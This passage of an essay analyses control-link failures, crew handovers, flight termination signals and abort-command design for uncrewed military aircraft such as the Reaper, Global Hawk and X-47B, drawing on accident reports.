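Latching is a disadvantage when the fallback itself is going wrong. If a corrupted route is taking the aircraft down towards a hillside, the pilot needs control at once, and having to press a button adds a step. But one press is quick, and a pilot who has noticed the descent has a reason to make it.

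The button alone would not be enough, because a hurried pilot might press it with the throttle still at idle. Engineers try to switch factory equipment between automatic and manual control without a sudden jump in output, which they call bumpless transfer. A ground station could do the same by ignoring the throttle lever until the pilot moves it to the engine's current setting. Alternatively, small motors could move the lever to follow the engine, so that the two already match when the pilot takes over.

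A simpler idea is to wait until the link has been steady for a few seconds. In April 2015 this would have blocked the momentary signal that turned the Predator off course. At Kanoya, where the problem was a wrong setting, a five-second wait would only have delayed the idle command from 18 to 23 seconds after touchdown, when the aircraft would still have been very low.

These protections should not apply to an order to stop an attack. A CCA that ignores its pilot's steering until the pilot deliberately resumes control should still act on an abort command as soon as it arrives.

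Approvals need the opposite treatment, and the safest rule is for a link loss to cancel them and for the pilot to have to approve the attack again. Otherwise, a pilot might approve a shot and then lose the link, and the CCA would break off as its fallback requires. If the pilot's tablet still shows the attack as approved and sends its current state when the link returns, the CCA could resume an attack that the pilot thinks is over. The old approval would then cause the same kind of problem as the idle throttle.

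### Handovers that came too late

On 12 December 2014 a Reaper's generator failed, leaving batteries that could power the aircraft for about an hour. Its own launch base was an hour away against the wind, while an emergency launch crew was 35 minutes away with a tailwind. The crew flying the Reaper turned it towards the emergency launch crew.

While the crew were programming the new route, the link dropped for about two minutes, and the aircraft began its stored emergency mission, which took it back towards the original base. The crew regained control and uploaded the route. They then switched off the satellite link to save the battery, so nobody could command the aircraft until the emergency crew made contact.

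The emergency crew was not ready because its station had a different version of the Reaper's software, and nobody had told the crew which version this aircraft needed. Loading the right one normally takes five to ten minutes. The U.S. Air Force reports that the aircraft circled nearby for about 20 minutes before the station made contact. By then the battery was too weak to lower the landing gear without risking a complete loss of power, and a supervisor ordered the crew to crash the aircraft in the mountains. The aircraft was carrying munitions, and nobody recovered the wreckage.

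The board's president thought the aircraft might have been saved if either the mission crew had passed on the software version or the pilot had lowered the landing gear before cutting the link. The guidance covered the software version only as "other pertinent information as required". Lowering the gear first is a good habit for any handover that interrupts contact, because the aircraft should already be in the state its next crew needs when the link is cut.

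Later Reapers can fly for longer after this failure because a separate alternator powers the electronics they need to stay in the air. One was still lost on 3 September 2023, after its pilot calculated the remaining flight time as though both power sources had failed and a supervisor added to the confusion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the crew decided to crash it in the sea near an American vessel and left it circling. The battery that powered the satellite link then ran out, and the aircraft circled with nobody in control for more than two hours until it had no fuel left. Investigators found that the crew could have saved it at any time before the battery ran out by setting the emergency mission to take it back to its launch crew.

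The Air Force is now removing some of these handovers, according to Creech Air Force Base's *SLR*. With automatic take-off and landing, one crew can fly a whole mission by satellite. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an exercise in North Dakota in which students did this, landing two Reapers. Fewer handovers mean fewer chances for a crew to take control with the throttle set wrongly. But if no launch crew is in place, nobody nearby can reach the aircraft by direct radio. A failing generator can cut the satellite link before it affects the engine, and the automatic landing system then has to work without help from a crew.

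### Stop commands that destroyed the aircraft

Test ranges often require an uncrewed aircraft to carry a flight termination system. This is a receiver, separate from the normal controls, that ends the flight when a range safety officer sends a particular signal. It has to work when everything else on the aircraft has failed, so designers put as few steps as possible between receiving the signal and ending the flight.

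On 29 March 1999, a prototype of the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, was flying at about 41,000 feet over the China Lake range in California when it received a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Staff at Nellis were testing their equipment for a later Global Hawk flight and did not intend to bring down this aircraft. It rolled into a programmed vertical dive and was destroyed. The Air Force blamed poor coordination of frequencies between the ranges.

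An aircraft at 41,000 feet has a radio horizon of about 250 nautical miles (460 km), so it can receive signals from ranges whose staff may not know it is flying. Everything on the Global Hawk worked, but the signal was genuine and the receiver had no way to detect that it was meant for another day.

Ordinary control links have a similar weakness. In September 2020, a Reaper slowing down after landing in Kuwait lost its link and began an uncontrolled turn off the runway when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same direct-radio frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021).

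Engineers can restrict each termination command to one aircraft on one flight by using a code that changes every time. This would have protected the Global Hawk from the Nellis test. It also adds a way for a real command to fail, because an officer who has loaded yesterday's code cannot stop an aircraft heading for a town. Crews would need to test the code before each take-off, with the mechanism that ends the flight disconnected.

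In the other documented case, a crew sent a stop command on purpose. On 18 January 2023 contractors were launching a Reaper at Victorville in California. They had missed a gauge reading of about 7 degrees for the wing's angle to the airflow, which should have read minus 1. Warnings went off as the aircraft reached take-off speed. The sensor operator, who had not noticed the speed, called for an abort. As the aircraft left the ground, the pilot said "Kill the GDT", the order to switch off the ground data terminal.

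The aircraft never rose above 18 feet. It hit the runway, veered off and suffered about $16 million in damage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, investigators named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause. When they repeated the flight in a simulator without cutting the link, the aircraft still stalled and landed hard, but the crew could control it until it stopped on the runway.

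The Kanoya accident came seven months after the one at Victorville, and its board faulted the crew partly for failing to cut the link. Both findings are reasonable. Cutting the link at Kanoya, where it had already failed, would have kept a bad throttle setting from reaching an aircraft that was flying itself well. At Victorville the link was working, so cutting it left nobody able to steer. A crew has a few seconds to tell these situations apart, and alarms sound in both. The switch would be safer if it depended less on their judgment. For example, it could block throttle and rudder commands during a lost-link climb but still let the crew steer and brake once the wheels were on the ground.

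### Calling off a landing in time

On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed Navy jet, landed twice on the aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush*. On its third approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, and it landed at Wallops Island in Virginia instead. By later accounts, the software alerted the operator, who followed the test plan and called off the carrier landing, although people often describe the diversion as the aircraft's own decision.

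This division of work is good because software can compare several navigation computers many times a second, which a person can't do. The team had chosen the airfield beforehand, so the operator did not have to invent a response under pressure. The abort was also much easier than most because the link was working and the jet had enough fuel to reach land. A false alarm would have meant one missed landing and some embarrassment for the Navy.

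### How easy should it be to stop?

A single mistake or stray signal can trigger an abort that is designed to work after one quick action. How much this matters depends on how often crews need the abort and how much harm an accidental one does.

Suppose crews need to destroy an aircraft by command once in 10,000 flights, and an unprotected system triggers that command by mistake once in 1,000. The system would then destroy ten aircraft needlessly for every one that crews needed to destroy. If a guarded switch and a coded signal cut the mistakes to one in 100,000 flights, there would be ten necessary terminations for each mistaken one. These safeguards also delay the command. If they add two seconds, a jet at 250 metres per second flies another 500 metres, which range operators can allow for by moving the safety boundary further out.

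The same arithmetic supports the opposite design for an order to break off an attack. Suppose one attack in 100 ought to be stopped, and a sensitive abort button also stops two in 100 by mistake. It makes sense to accept twice as many mistaken aborts as necessary ones, because a mistaken abort usually means a missed opportunity, while a failed abort may kill the passengers of an airliner. The figures in both examples are invented, and an air force would have to replace them with its own.

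The accident reports do not show how often crews called off a shot, how many seconds they had left or how often they were too late. None of the accidents involved an attempt to stop a weapon, and when a crew steers a missile into empty ground, no accident board investigates because no aircraft has been lost. Strike videos and weapon logs could provide these figures.
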